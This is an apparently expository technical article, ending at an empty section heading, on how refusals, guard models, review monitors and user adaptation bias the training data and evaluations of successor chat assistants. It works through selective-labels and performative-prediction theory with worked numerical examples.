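# Selective labelling and performative feedback in training data from deployed models

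## How a deployed model decides which data its successor learns from

Companies that run chat assistants train new models partly on records of how people used the old ones. OpenAI, for instance, says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information that users provide or generate. Such records are an unrepresentative sample because the old model helped produce them. It refused some requests, leaving no answers to judge. An automated monitor selected only some conversations for staff to read. Users also learned what the assistant would accept and changed what they typed.

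Two bodies of theory describe these effects. One covers *selective labels*, which exist only for cases where an earlier decision went one way. A label is whatever a model learns to predict or reproduce about a case, such as whether a borrower repaid, whether a reply was harmful, or which of two answers was better. The other, performative prediction, covers *performative feedback*, the change that deploying a model causes in later data because people or systems respond to it. Developers normally retrain a model on fresh data to remove its mistakes. The question is when retraining on data affected in these ways corrects the old model's errors, and when it preserves or enlarges them.

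### How an assistant learns to answer and to refuse

A language model starts out able to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on requests paired with the replies they want, which raises the probability of those replies. This method needs replies that someone is willing to endorse.

Preference training needs comparisons between replies. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic finds workers for this "preference selection" through data platforms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

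Ordinary conversation can supply a similar signal. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method computes the probability the model assigns to each word of its reply, with and without the complaint in its context. Training then discourages the words that the complaint made less probable.

Refusal training applies these same methods to requests that developers do not want the assistant to fulfil. Developers pair such requests with refusals, or reward a refusal more than an answer. If they go too far, the assistant also refuses requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal.

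A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or a response is harmful. The guard in *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, reads a prompt and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The project also trained a refusal detector on data that pair safe prompts with safe responses and unsafe prompts with refusals. This is a sensible way to teach a classifier what a refusal looks like, but the data contain no safe prompts that were wrongly refused and no unsafe prompts that were answered.

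### One request, from prompt to training set

Suppose a nurse asks a chat assistant how much paracetamol would poison an adult. She wants the figure for her work, but someone planning to harm themselves could type the same sentence.

A guard model first reads a user's question and marks it safe or unsafe. This is the earliest label on record, and it is only a prediction, since nobody has checked who the user is or what they want. If the guard blocks the question, the record may end there, and it may not look like a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek often returned an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk", although the request was correctly formatted. An engineer who removes failed calls from a log would remove these too. Developers sometimes knowingly accept wrongful blocks. Anthropic, for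 example, chose a wide safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers around Fable 5.1 and expects them to stop some benign uses.

Instead of refusing a filtered request, a developer can pass it to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of such a fallback for the earlier Fable 5, which sent requests that tripped its filters to Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. When one did occur, the log contains Opus's full answer and the user's reaction to it, but not what Fable would have written.

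If the guard lets the nurse's question through, the assistant either answers or refuses. Reviewers can judge whether an answer gives the right dose, whether its wording is dangerous, and whether another answer would have been better, but a refusal gives them very little to assess. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models decline requests, examined 144 bare refusals from one model and found that 72% of them read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, which at least record how the model interpreted the request.

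After a model replies, the user either reacts or leaves. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted these reactions in two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat. Users praised the reply, rephrased their request, pointed out an error (with or without correcting it), or asked for something the reply left out. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Hardly any of it concerned refusals, because refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies sampled from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat.

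A user's reaction is also a poor label for safety. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing improper requests. A successor that learned to repeat whatever users praised would learn to comply with some requests it should refuse.

A monitor may flag the conversation for review. OpenAI (2025), writing about child safety, describes combining human review with classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The flag is another prediction, and it can affect how the model responds to the user later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse more broadly with users flagged as potentially high risk. If the nurse is mistakenly flagged this way, the model will answer fewer of her later questions,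 which will leave less evidence that the flag was wrong.

A human reviewer who reads a flagged conversation adds a judgement from outside the exchange. An unflagged conversation that nobody reads gets no such judgement, and the obvious shortcut is to label it harmless. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied the same shortcut in medicine, where datasets often record untested patients as free of the disease. If *y* = 1 for a patient who has the disease and *t* = 1 for a patient who was tested, and both are 0 otherwise, the recorded label is *y* × *t*. This is zero for healthy patients and also for sick patients who were not tested. In chat data, the shortcut similarly labels a harmful conversation as harmless when the monitor misses it.

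How long a company stores conversations determines which of these labels it can obtain. Retention terms differ between products. Users of Fable 5, for example, had to allow 30 days of retention, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some harms come to light late, and the company can't label a conversation it has already deleted.

Finally, developers choose what enters the next training set, partly by using classifiers. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful and sensitive content in the training data for GPT-5.6. If the guard flagged the nurse's question as dangerous, a similar classifier may well drop it here, and she would not know to complain. Tests of the next model can also depend on earlier models. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from difficult production conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally,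 and it warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Such tests help developers repair failures that someone has noticed.

The process described so far is one pass through the pipeline, but training may become continuous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training on a fixed collection of user conversations and proposes as the next step a deployed model that keeps updating on its own. Every selection above would then repeat with each update.

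### What a refusal hides

If the assistant refuses to answer the nurse, her record lacks the answer, her reaction to it, and any harm or benefit it would have caused. Developers can often recover the answer by generating it privately and showing it to a reviewer instead of the user. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, that could write such answers. The result may differ from what the public model would have written, but a pharmacist could still check the dose.

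Harm is harder to determine, because it depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. A reviewer can label the text as dangerous, but nobody can observe harm that never took place, and simulating it gives only limited evidence. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company still classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

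A user's reaction to an output they never saw is just as hard to reconstruct. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that writes several drafts, predicts how the user would respond to each, and shows only one. Training the assistant to make those predictions requires a reply to every draft, but the user replies only to the one shown. The researchers used a simulated user to generate replies to the others. This makes training possible, but the predictions can be no better than the simulation.

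There is some evidence on how much is lost when a model takes the user's place. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, the larger model fixed 70% of faults without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% without and 53% with. The researchers then asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the fault. It chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

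Those two percentages are less reliable than they look, because a model also decided which revisions counted as repaired. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its verdicts were much more reliable on replies in which the researchers had planted errors (0.81). On those replies the judge did better, with 54.6% and 80.9%, but it still missed many genuine repairs. Users evidently notice faults that a capable model overlooks, which is a reason not to use a model to fill in the reactions of people who got no answer.

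### A hidden label and a changed case

Both effects are easiest to see in lending. A bank that declines an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. The decision doesn't change her finances, but it leaves her record without a label, which is the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates performative feedback with a bank that grants a loan but charges a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the bank sees an outcome that its own prediction helped to bring about.

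In the chat case, the nurse's question went unanswered, so the missing verdict on it is an example of selective labelling. Performative feedback begins when she and her colleagues learn that the word "poison" triggers refusals and start asking for the "maximum safe dose" instead. Fewer honest users then write "poison", so a larger share of the people who still do may mean harm. A successor trained on the new logs would treat the word as a stronger sign of harmful intent than its predecessor did, and the new data would support that inference.

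Selective labelling and performative feedback call for different evidence. A lender can uncover missing labels by exploration, which means granting some loans it would usually decline and seeing whether they are repaid. But even a complete set of labels for current cases would not show how people will behave under a new model.

Lenders faced the problem of hidden labels long before chat assistants existed. They call it *reject inference* when they try to work out how declined applicants would have behaved, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, trace a literature on it back to at least 1993. They point out that accepted customers are those the old model rated least risky, so testing a new model only on those customers makes it look better than it is. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows rejected applicants through their later credit reports and uses their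 record on other loans as a hint of how they would have behaved. A chat company usually has no comparable record of what a refused user did next. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

The problem's current name, "selective labels", comes from research on bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm, but its data showed new crimes only among defendants whom a judge had released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the general problem.

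D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering selective labelling in small loans and noticing that the missing data were one-sided. Repayment data existed for loans that the officers had approved and the new system would reject, but not for loans that the officers had refused and the system would approve. Chat logs have the same gap. They can show what a stricter successor would lose, because they contain the old answers, but they are worst at exposing over-refusal because they contain no answers to the requests that a more permissive successor would newly accept.

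Performative feedback has its roots in economics. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, begin its history with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was about, and so could not be relied on. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct under certain conditions. If a forecast *p* between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome *R*(*p*) in the same range, and *R* is continuous, then *R*(*p*) = *p* for at least one value of *p*, and a forecast published at that value comes true. Perdomo and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning, where retraining the model takes the place of revising the forecast.

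However, a forecast can come true without having been a good one to make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the points where retraining stops changing a model to echo chambers, because the new data never contradicts the model's predictions. This could happen with the nurse's question. If developers pair it with the logged refusal, the next model learns to refuse it too, and the next log will contain the same refusal. But if she rephrased the question, got her answer and thanked the assistant, and someone linked the two messages, the next model could learn from the same log to answer her original wording.

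## Theory of labels that exist only for some decisions

Suppose each request to an assistant has recorded features *X*, such as its text and the messages before it. The decision *O* is 1 if the assistant answers and 0 if it refuses. The label *Y* is 1 if a reviewer would judge the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A refused request also has a value of *Y*, because an answer to it would have been either harmful or not, but the log contains *Y* only where *O* = 1. *The Selective Labels Problem* described this situation for human decision-makers such as bail judges, and the same set-up applies to a model.

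### What a log can identify

A successor that must handle every request needs P(*Y* | *X*), the chance that an answer to a request with features *X* would be harmful. Training on the logged labels estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *O* = 1), the chance among requests that the old assistant answered. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as answering a different question. In lending, for example, the model learns how often people repay when a loan officer already expected them to.

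*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that, as the log grows, a model's error rate on labelled cases converges to its error rate among cases with *O* = 1, which generally differs from its error rate among all cases.

To see what is missing, write *e*(*X*) for the propensity P(*O* = 1 | *X*), the probability that a case with features *X* receives the decision that reveals its label. Then

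P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = *e*(*X*) · P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *O* = 1) + (1 − *e*(*X*)) · P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *O* = 0).

The log supplies everything on the right except the last factor, the rate of harm among refused requests with those features.

A developer can do without that factor if two conditions hold. The first is that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the recorded features, whether a label is missing does not depend on its value. Despite the name, the decisions themselves need not be random, and a bank that decides strictly by recorded income meets the condition. Answered and refused requests with the same features are then harmful equally often, so the developer can use the rate among the answered ones for both. The second condition is *overlap*, also called common support, which means that *e*(*X*) is above zero for every kind of case that occurs. The developer has no logged rate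 for some kinds of request if overlap fails, and has the wrong rate if labels are not missing at random.

### Weighting the labels that exist

Even when both conditions hold, the labelled cases come in the wrong proportions, because the assistant answers some kinds of request more often than others. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by counting each labelled case 1/*e*(*X*) times. The derivation is short:

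E[*O* · *Y* / *e*(*X*)] = E[ E(*O* · *Y* | *X*) / *e*(*X*) ]

= E[ *e*(*X*) · P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) / *e*(*X*) ]

= E[ P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) ] = P(*Y* = 1).

The first line averages within each value of *X* and then across the values. The second uses the missing-at-random assumption to replace the average of *O* · *Y* with the product of two averages. The third cancels *e*(*X*), which must not be zero. If we replace *Y* with a model's error on each case, the same steps give the model's average error over all requests, which training should minimise.

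An assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 contain the word "poison". It answers all of the other 800, and 16 of those answers are harmful. It also answers a random quarter of the "poison" requests, and 10 of those 50 answers are harmful. In the raw log, 26 of 850 answers are harmful, or 3.1%. If each "poison" answer is instead weighted by four, the total is 16 + 4 × 10 = 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%. That is the true figure if the 50 answered requests are typical of all 200.

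### Why weighting cannot undo a firm refusal

Now suppose the assistant refuses every request containing "poison". Those requests have a propensity of zero and would need a weight of 1/0. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) points out that weighting then fails because it divides by zero, while the alternative, a model fitted to the labelled cases, has to extrapolate. In practice there may be no error message, because a program that adds up only labelled cases never reaches the ones it can't weight. Here it would report 16 harmful answers in 1,000, or 1.6%, as if all 200 refused requests were harmless. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), which studies how to learn new decision rules from logs of old ones, warns that such gaps can badly mislead the learner.

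The assistant reacted to a word that the log contains, so no unrecorded factor is involved here. Any fixed rule based on recorded features makes labels missing at random, because the features fully determine the decision and leave nothing else in it that could vary with *Y*. But such a rule also gives every case a propensity of exactly 0 or 1. A guard that blocks everything scoring above 0.8 leaves no labels above 0.8, however complete the records are.

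De-Arteaga and colleagues find the same problem in bail decisions. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model has no examples of how they would behave if released. The researchers propose inferring the missing labels from experts' decisions where those decisions are consistent, which adds the assumption that the experts are right.

A longer log helps if a kind of case is missing by chance. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) explains that if a rule excludes that kind of case, neither more data nor exact knowledge of the propensities will help. Chat assistants can fall between these situations, because a language model samples its words and may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next. But if the assistant answers a certain kind of request only once in ten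 thousand attempts, a single label has to represent ten thousand cases, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that one answer happened to be harmful.

Analysts often drop cases with extreme weights. *DOLCE* (2025) objects that this typically changes the population under study, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about the cases the old rule excluded. Anyone studying over-refusal needs to know about those cases.

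The gap can also outlast the model that caused it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) reports a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a fixed threshold may prevent later policies from matching the best one available. If the existing policy instead accepts every kind of case with nonzero probability, the best policy can be learned.

Wei then asks whether a decision-maker should keep collecting labels. In his model, applicants look identical, their success rate is unknown, and the only way to learn more about it is to accept someone. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy starts out lenient, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and permanently stops accepting once the estimated success rate falls too low. An unlucky run of failures can therefore permanently shut out a good group. If the aim is instead to maximize average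 reward over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. In this model, a developer who cares mostly about near-term results could reasonably leave a mistaken refusal in place.

### When the log omits what the decision used

Unrecorded factors add a second problem. Suppose again that the assistant answers 50 of the 200 "poison" requests, but instead of choosing at random, it answers only the 50 users whose earlier messages showed that they worked in health care. The company deletes those messages before training. Only one of the 50 answers is harmful, while 39 of the 150 refused requests would have led to harmful answers, so the total is still 40.

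In the log, the assistant now answers one kind of request a quarter of the time, so overlap seems to hold. Weighting gives 16 + 4 × 1 = 20 in 1,000, or 2.0%, but the true rate is still 5.6%. The labels are missing not at random, and this can't be detected from the log.

Keeping the earlier messages would fix this but expose the other problem. The developer could then separate the health workers, whom the assistant always answered, from everyone else, whom it always refused. Labels would be missing at random, but the second group would have no overlap. The developer still couldn't estimate the rate of harm, but would know which requests lacked labels.

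Which problem matters more depends on whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. D'Amour notes that people may rely on intangibles that nobody records, whereas the inputs to an AI system are usually known exactly. For a company that keeps full logs of an automatic filter, the main problem is therefore overlap. Decisions by judges and loan officers raise both problems, and researchers who study them often look for extra information, such as cases assigned by chance to a strict or a lenient judge.

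### Bounds that need no assumptions

Without assumptions about the unlabelled cases, anywhere from none to all of them could be harmful. If a share *m* of a group is unlabelled and a fraction *r* of the labelled cases is harmful, the group's true rate of harm lies between (1 − *m*)*r* and (1 − *m*)*r* + *m*, an interval of width *m*. When the assistant refuses all 200 "poison" requests, *m* is 0.2 and the overall rate lies between 1.6% and 21.6%. Among the "poison" requests alone, *m* is 1 and the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

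This interval is for the share of cases that are truly positive. It does not apply to recall (also called the "true positive rate"), which is the share of positive cases that a model catches. Recall behaves differently because the hidden labels affect its denominator, the total number of positive cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives bounds for both.

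Comparing two rules is easier than assessing one, because the cases they treat alike cancel out. D'Amour gives the width of the bound on the difference as the share of cases that the old decider refused and the new one would accept, multiplied by a factor for the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Suppose a successor would answer 30 of the 200 refused requests and treat the rest as before. If a wrongful refusal and a harmful answer count equally, its error rate could be anywhere from 3 percentage points lower than the old model's to 3 points higher. This interval always includes zero when the successor only relaxes refusals, so no one can tell from the logs alone that such a model is better.

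Assumptions can narrow the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues let an analyst assume a limit on how far the rate among unlabelled cases differs from the rate among labelled ones. If a developer assumes that refused requests are at most five times as likely to be harmful as answered ones, and 2% of answered requests are harmful, then at most 10% of refused requests are harmful. The overall rate then lies between 1.6% and 3.6%. This range excludes the 5.6% from the earlier example, in which "poison" requests were ten times as risky as the others.

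Researchers can also ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. Using data from an Australian bank, Rambachan and colleagues found that a credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants when the researchers ignored unrecorded factors. They then calculated how strong those factors would have to be for the difference to disappear, so readers can judge whether that strength is plausible.

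### What work in 2026 adds

Economists call this approach *partial identification*. It gives a range when the data can't determine a single value. Even a wide range may be enough to choose between two rules. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, test an existing rule by filling in every missing label with that rule's own decision. This favours the existing rule as much as possible, since it then makes no errors on unlabelled cases. If an alternative is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the missing labels are.

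For instance, suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations of one kind as harmful. Reviewers read 80 of them and find 70 harmless. Even if the remaining 20 are all harmful, treating the whole group as harmless causes 30 errors, compared with 70 for flagging it. Had reviewers read only 40 and found 35 harmless, treating the group as harmless would cause 65 errors in the worst case, compared with 35 for flagging it, so the data would not show which choice is better. The full method requires accuracy to improve for two groups of people without making the rule less fair between them. It also requires some labels of both values for every kind of case, so it can't help with a firm refusal.

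Another approach uses language models to extract information from conversations that users did not rate. Users with strong opinions are more likely to leave a rating, so the ratings are missing not at random. Without assumptions about the missing ratings, the average on a scale from 1 to *M* can only be placed within an interval whose width is (*M* − 1) times the share missing. With five stars and 80% missing, that is 3.2 stars. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) narrows this interval by having a language model assess every transcript.

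The assessments can be inaccurate, because the method assumes only that, among users with the same true opinion and recorded features, the model's assessment does not depend on whether they left a rating. For example, if the model marks 80% of satisfied users' conversations as "resolved", 20% of dissatisfied users' conversations, and half of the unrated conversations, then half of the users who left no rating must have been satisfied. With five possible ratings and a crude assessment, several mixtures of opinion usually fit, so the result is an interval. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the intervals were about 89% narrower than those without the assessments. For chat assistants, this could help with users who read an answer and left without comment, though a refused request has no answer in its transcript to assess.

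Agreement among several models isn't enough reason to trust their verdict, because they may all share the same mistake. The usual statistical method for combining raters assumes that their errors are independent once the truth is known. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without this assumption, a panel of model verdicts yields only a range for the true rate. The paper narrows this range with outside calibration, meaning cases with known answers that show how often the raters are right.

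### Flagged conversations and verification bias

A monitor's flags create the same problem as refusals, except that the label depends on a person reviewing the conversation instead of the model answering. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the monitor flags 150 conversations, including 60 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
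| Unflagged | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reviewers who read every flagged conversation and no others can measure the monitor's precision, which is 40% (60 of 150 flags are correct), but not its recall. If the company counts every unflagged conversation as harmless, the monitor's recall appears to be 100%, because the records contain only the 60 harmful conversations it caught. Its true recall is 60%. A monitor that caught only six harmful conversations would also appear to have 100% recall.

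Without assumptions about the unreviewed conversations, the share of all conversations that are harmful could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.1%. The width of that interval equals the share of conversations that were not reviewed. The monitor's recall could be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%.

These labels also distort comparisons with a better monitor. Suppose a new monitor also flags 150 conversations but catches 80 harmful ones, 50 that the old monitor caught and 30 that it missed. Its true precision is 53% and its true recall is 80%, both higher than the old monitor's. Under the old labels, however, the 30 new catches count as false alarms, so the new monitor appears to have a precision of 33% and a recall of 83%, both lower than the old monitor's. Training on these labels would likewise train a successor to treat the 40 harmful conversations that the old monitor missed as harmless.

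In medicine, this is known as verification bias, where patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out unverified patients makes a test's sensitivity (recall) look too high and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, look too low.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Using only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. The correction is again inverse-propensity weighting. Each biopsied patient counts as 100/75 patients if the scan was abnormal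 and as 10 if it was normal. This gives an estimated 67 or so cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

This correction works only if nothing besides the scan influenced who had a biopsy. It would fail if doctors also chose patients because of worrying symptoms that they did not record. A company can avoid the problem by choosing unflagged conversations for review at random, because it then knows every propensity and none is zero. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) sets out this design for algorithms that search medical records. Reviewers read every case the algorithm marks positive, which gives its exact precision. They also read a random sample of the negatives and weight it up to estimate how many cases the algorithm missed.

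In the chat example, a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations would contain about two harmful ones, each representing 19.7 harmful conversations among all those unflagged. Finding two gives an estimated recall of 60%, which is almost exactly right. Finding one gives 75%, and finding four gives 43%. There is about a 12% chance of finding none, which would bring the estimate back to 100%. Even with 2,000 reviews, the estimate would usually fall between about 50% and 80%.

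Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example with 500 patients, finding one cancer instead of two among the biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Tang and colleagues suggest using a first round of reviews to decide which cases to review next, for instance by sampling more heavily from those the algorithm rated as riskier. In their simulations, this improved precision when the missed cases were concentrated in identifiable risk groups, but did little when the risk scores were uninformative.

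The same difficulty arose in a real chat service. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations with a mental-health chatbot without seeing the automated monitor's verdicts. They found six that involved suicide or self-harm, all of which the monitor had flagged. Because there were only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's recall ran from 54% to 100%.

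## Theory of retraining on data the model has influenced

If reviewers could correctly label every request, including those the assistant refused, that would solve the problem of selective labels and leave only performative feedback.

### Stable and optimal models

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. For an assistant, this distribution describes how often users send each kind of request and how often each kind is harmful. It depends only on the deployed model, not on earlier ones, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

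A loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case *z*. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*z*; θ) ], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data its own deployment produces. *Repeated risk minimisation* means training on the data the current model produced, deploying the result, and repeating. The model stops changing once it is stable.

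Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θ*X*. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The loss is the squared error. Retraining on data from model θ gives μ + εθ, so the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, is θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at the optimal model, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

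Take μ = 0.12, ε = 0.2 and *X* = 1. The stable model predicts heads with probability 65%, the coin lands heads 65% of the time, and the average loss is 0.2275. The optimal model predicts 70% and the coin lands heads only 66% of the time, but the average loss is lower, at 0.226. Its forecast is four points too high, but it moves the coin's odds further from 50–50, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who retrained on the optimal model's data would lower the forecast to 66%, and further retraining would bring it back towards 65%.

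Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss *learning* (fitting the current data better) and *steering* (changing the data so that it is easier to fit). Ordinary retraining optimizes only for learning.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*d*. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
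- The smoothness β limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If a case moves by a distance *d*, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β*d*.
- The convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. If γ is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

Suppose two deployed models differ by a distance *d*. Their data then differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss at any point by at most βε*d*. In a bowl with curvature γ, such a change moves the lowest point by at most εβ*d*/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and

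distance from it after *k* rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)*ᵏ* × distance at the start.

Ten rounds reduce the distance to a thousandth of its original value or less if the ratio is 0.5, but are only guaranteed to reduce it to about 35% if the ratio is 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that removing any one condition can stop retraining from converging. In one example, the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, and retraining flips between the two ends of the allowed range however weakly the model influences the data.

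### Why large neural networks fall outside the theorem

The loss of a large neural network is not a bowl-shaped function of its parameters. For instance, swapping two internal units changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the loss can't have a single lowest point.

The condition on sensitivity is doubtful too. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that data can change abruptly when people act on a cut-off. In their example, Wisconsin schools gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and the actual graduation rate jumped at that threshold. An assistant that refuses every request above a certain risk score also has a cut-off, so a tiny change in a request's score can change what the user does next.

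Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the convexity problem by working with predictions instead of parameters, because squared error is convex in the prediction whatever network produced it. If similar predictions lead to sufficiently similar data, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions, or at least close to one. They tested this with neural networks on real data and a simulated response modelled on social media moderation, in which people whose posts are rejected change features that are easy to alter and resubmit, much as a user might reword a refused request.

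This result requires a stricter measure of similarity, the χ² divergence. It divides by the probability of each kind of case, so it is infinite if one model's data lack a kind of case that another's contain. The theorem therefore applies when users reword some of their requests, but not when they stop sending one kind of request altogether.

### A weak signal and a strong model

The theorems above assume that the model's influence is limited. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when most of what the data contain comes from the model itself. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. He assumes that the average outcome for a case *x* is

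α*f\**(*x*) + *b* *f*ₜ(*x*).

Here *f\** is the *stable signal*, such as the quality of the video, which doesn't depend on the model. The current model's prediction is *f*ₜ, and α and *b* are the strengths of the two influences. (Hardt writes β for *b*, but β already stands for smoothness here.)

The next model chooses a prediction *p* for each case to minimise the average of (*p* − *Y*)² + δ*p*², where *Y* is the observed outcome and δ is an optional penalty on large predictions. If the average outcome is *m*, setting the derivative to zero gives 2(*p* − *m*) + 2δ*p* = 0, so *p* = *m*/(1 + δ). Substituting the average outcome for *m* gives the update:

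*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f\** + *b* *f*ₜ) / (1 + δ).

This leaves the prediction unchanged at α*f\**/(1 + δ − *b*), and each round multiplies the distance from that point by *b*/(1 + δ).

Now suppose that watch time is 10% quality and 90% model influence, with no penalty. A video deserves 8 minutes, but the first model predicts 3. The platform gives it a poor position, and people watch it for 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5 minutes on average. The next model predicts 3.5, the one after it predicts 3.95, and the predictions gradually approach 8. Each round of retraining cuts the error by 10%, so the error takes 7 rounds to halve and 22 to fall to a tenth, which is almost two years if the platform retrains monthly.

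Hardt also shows how to calculate the stable prediction without waiting for repeated retraining to reach it. The prediction rose by 0.5 and then by 0.45, so *b* is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The part of the 3.5 minutes that did not come from the model is then 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and the stable prediction is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. This works only if neither the signal nor the model's influence changes between rounds. With real logs, sampling error in the two small changes could also cause a large error in the result.

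### Damping a model whose influence is stronger

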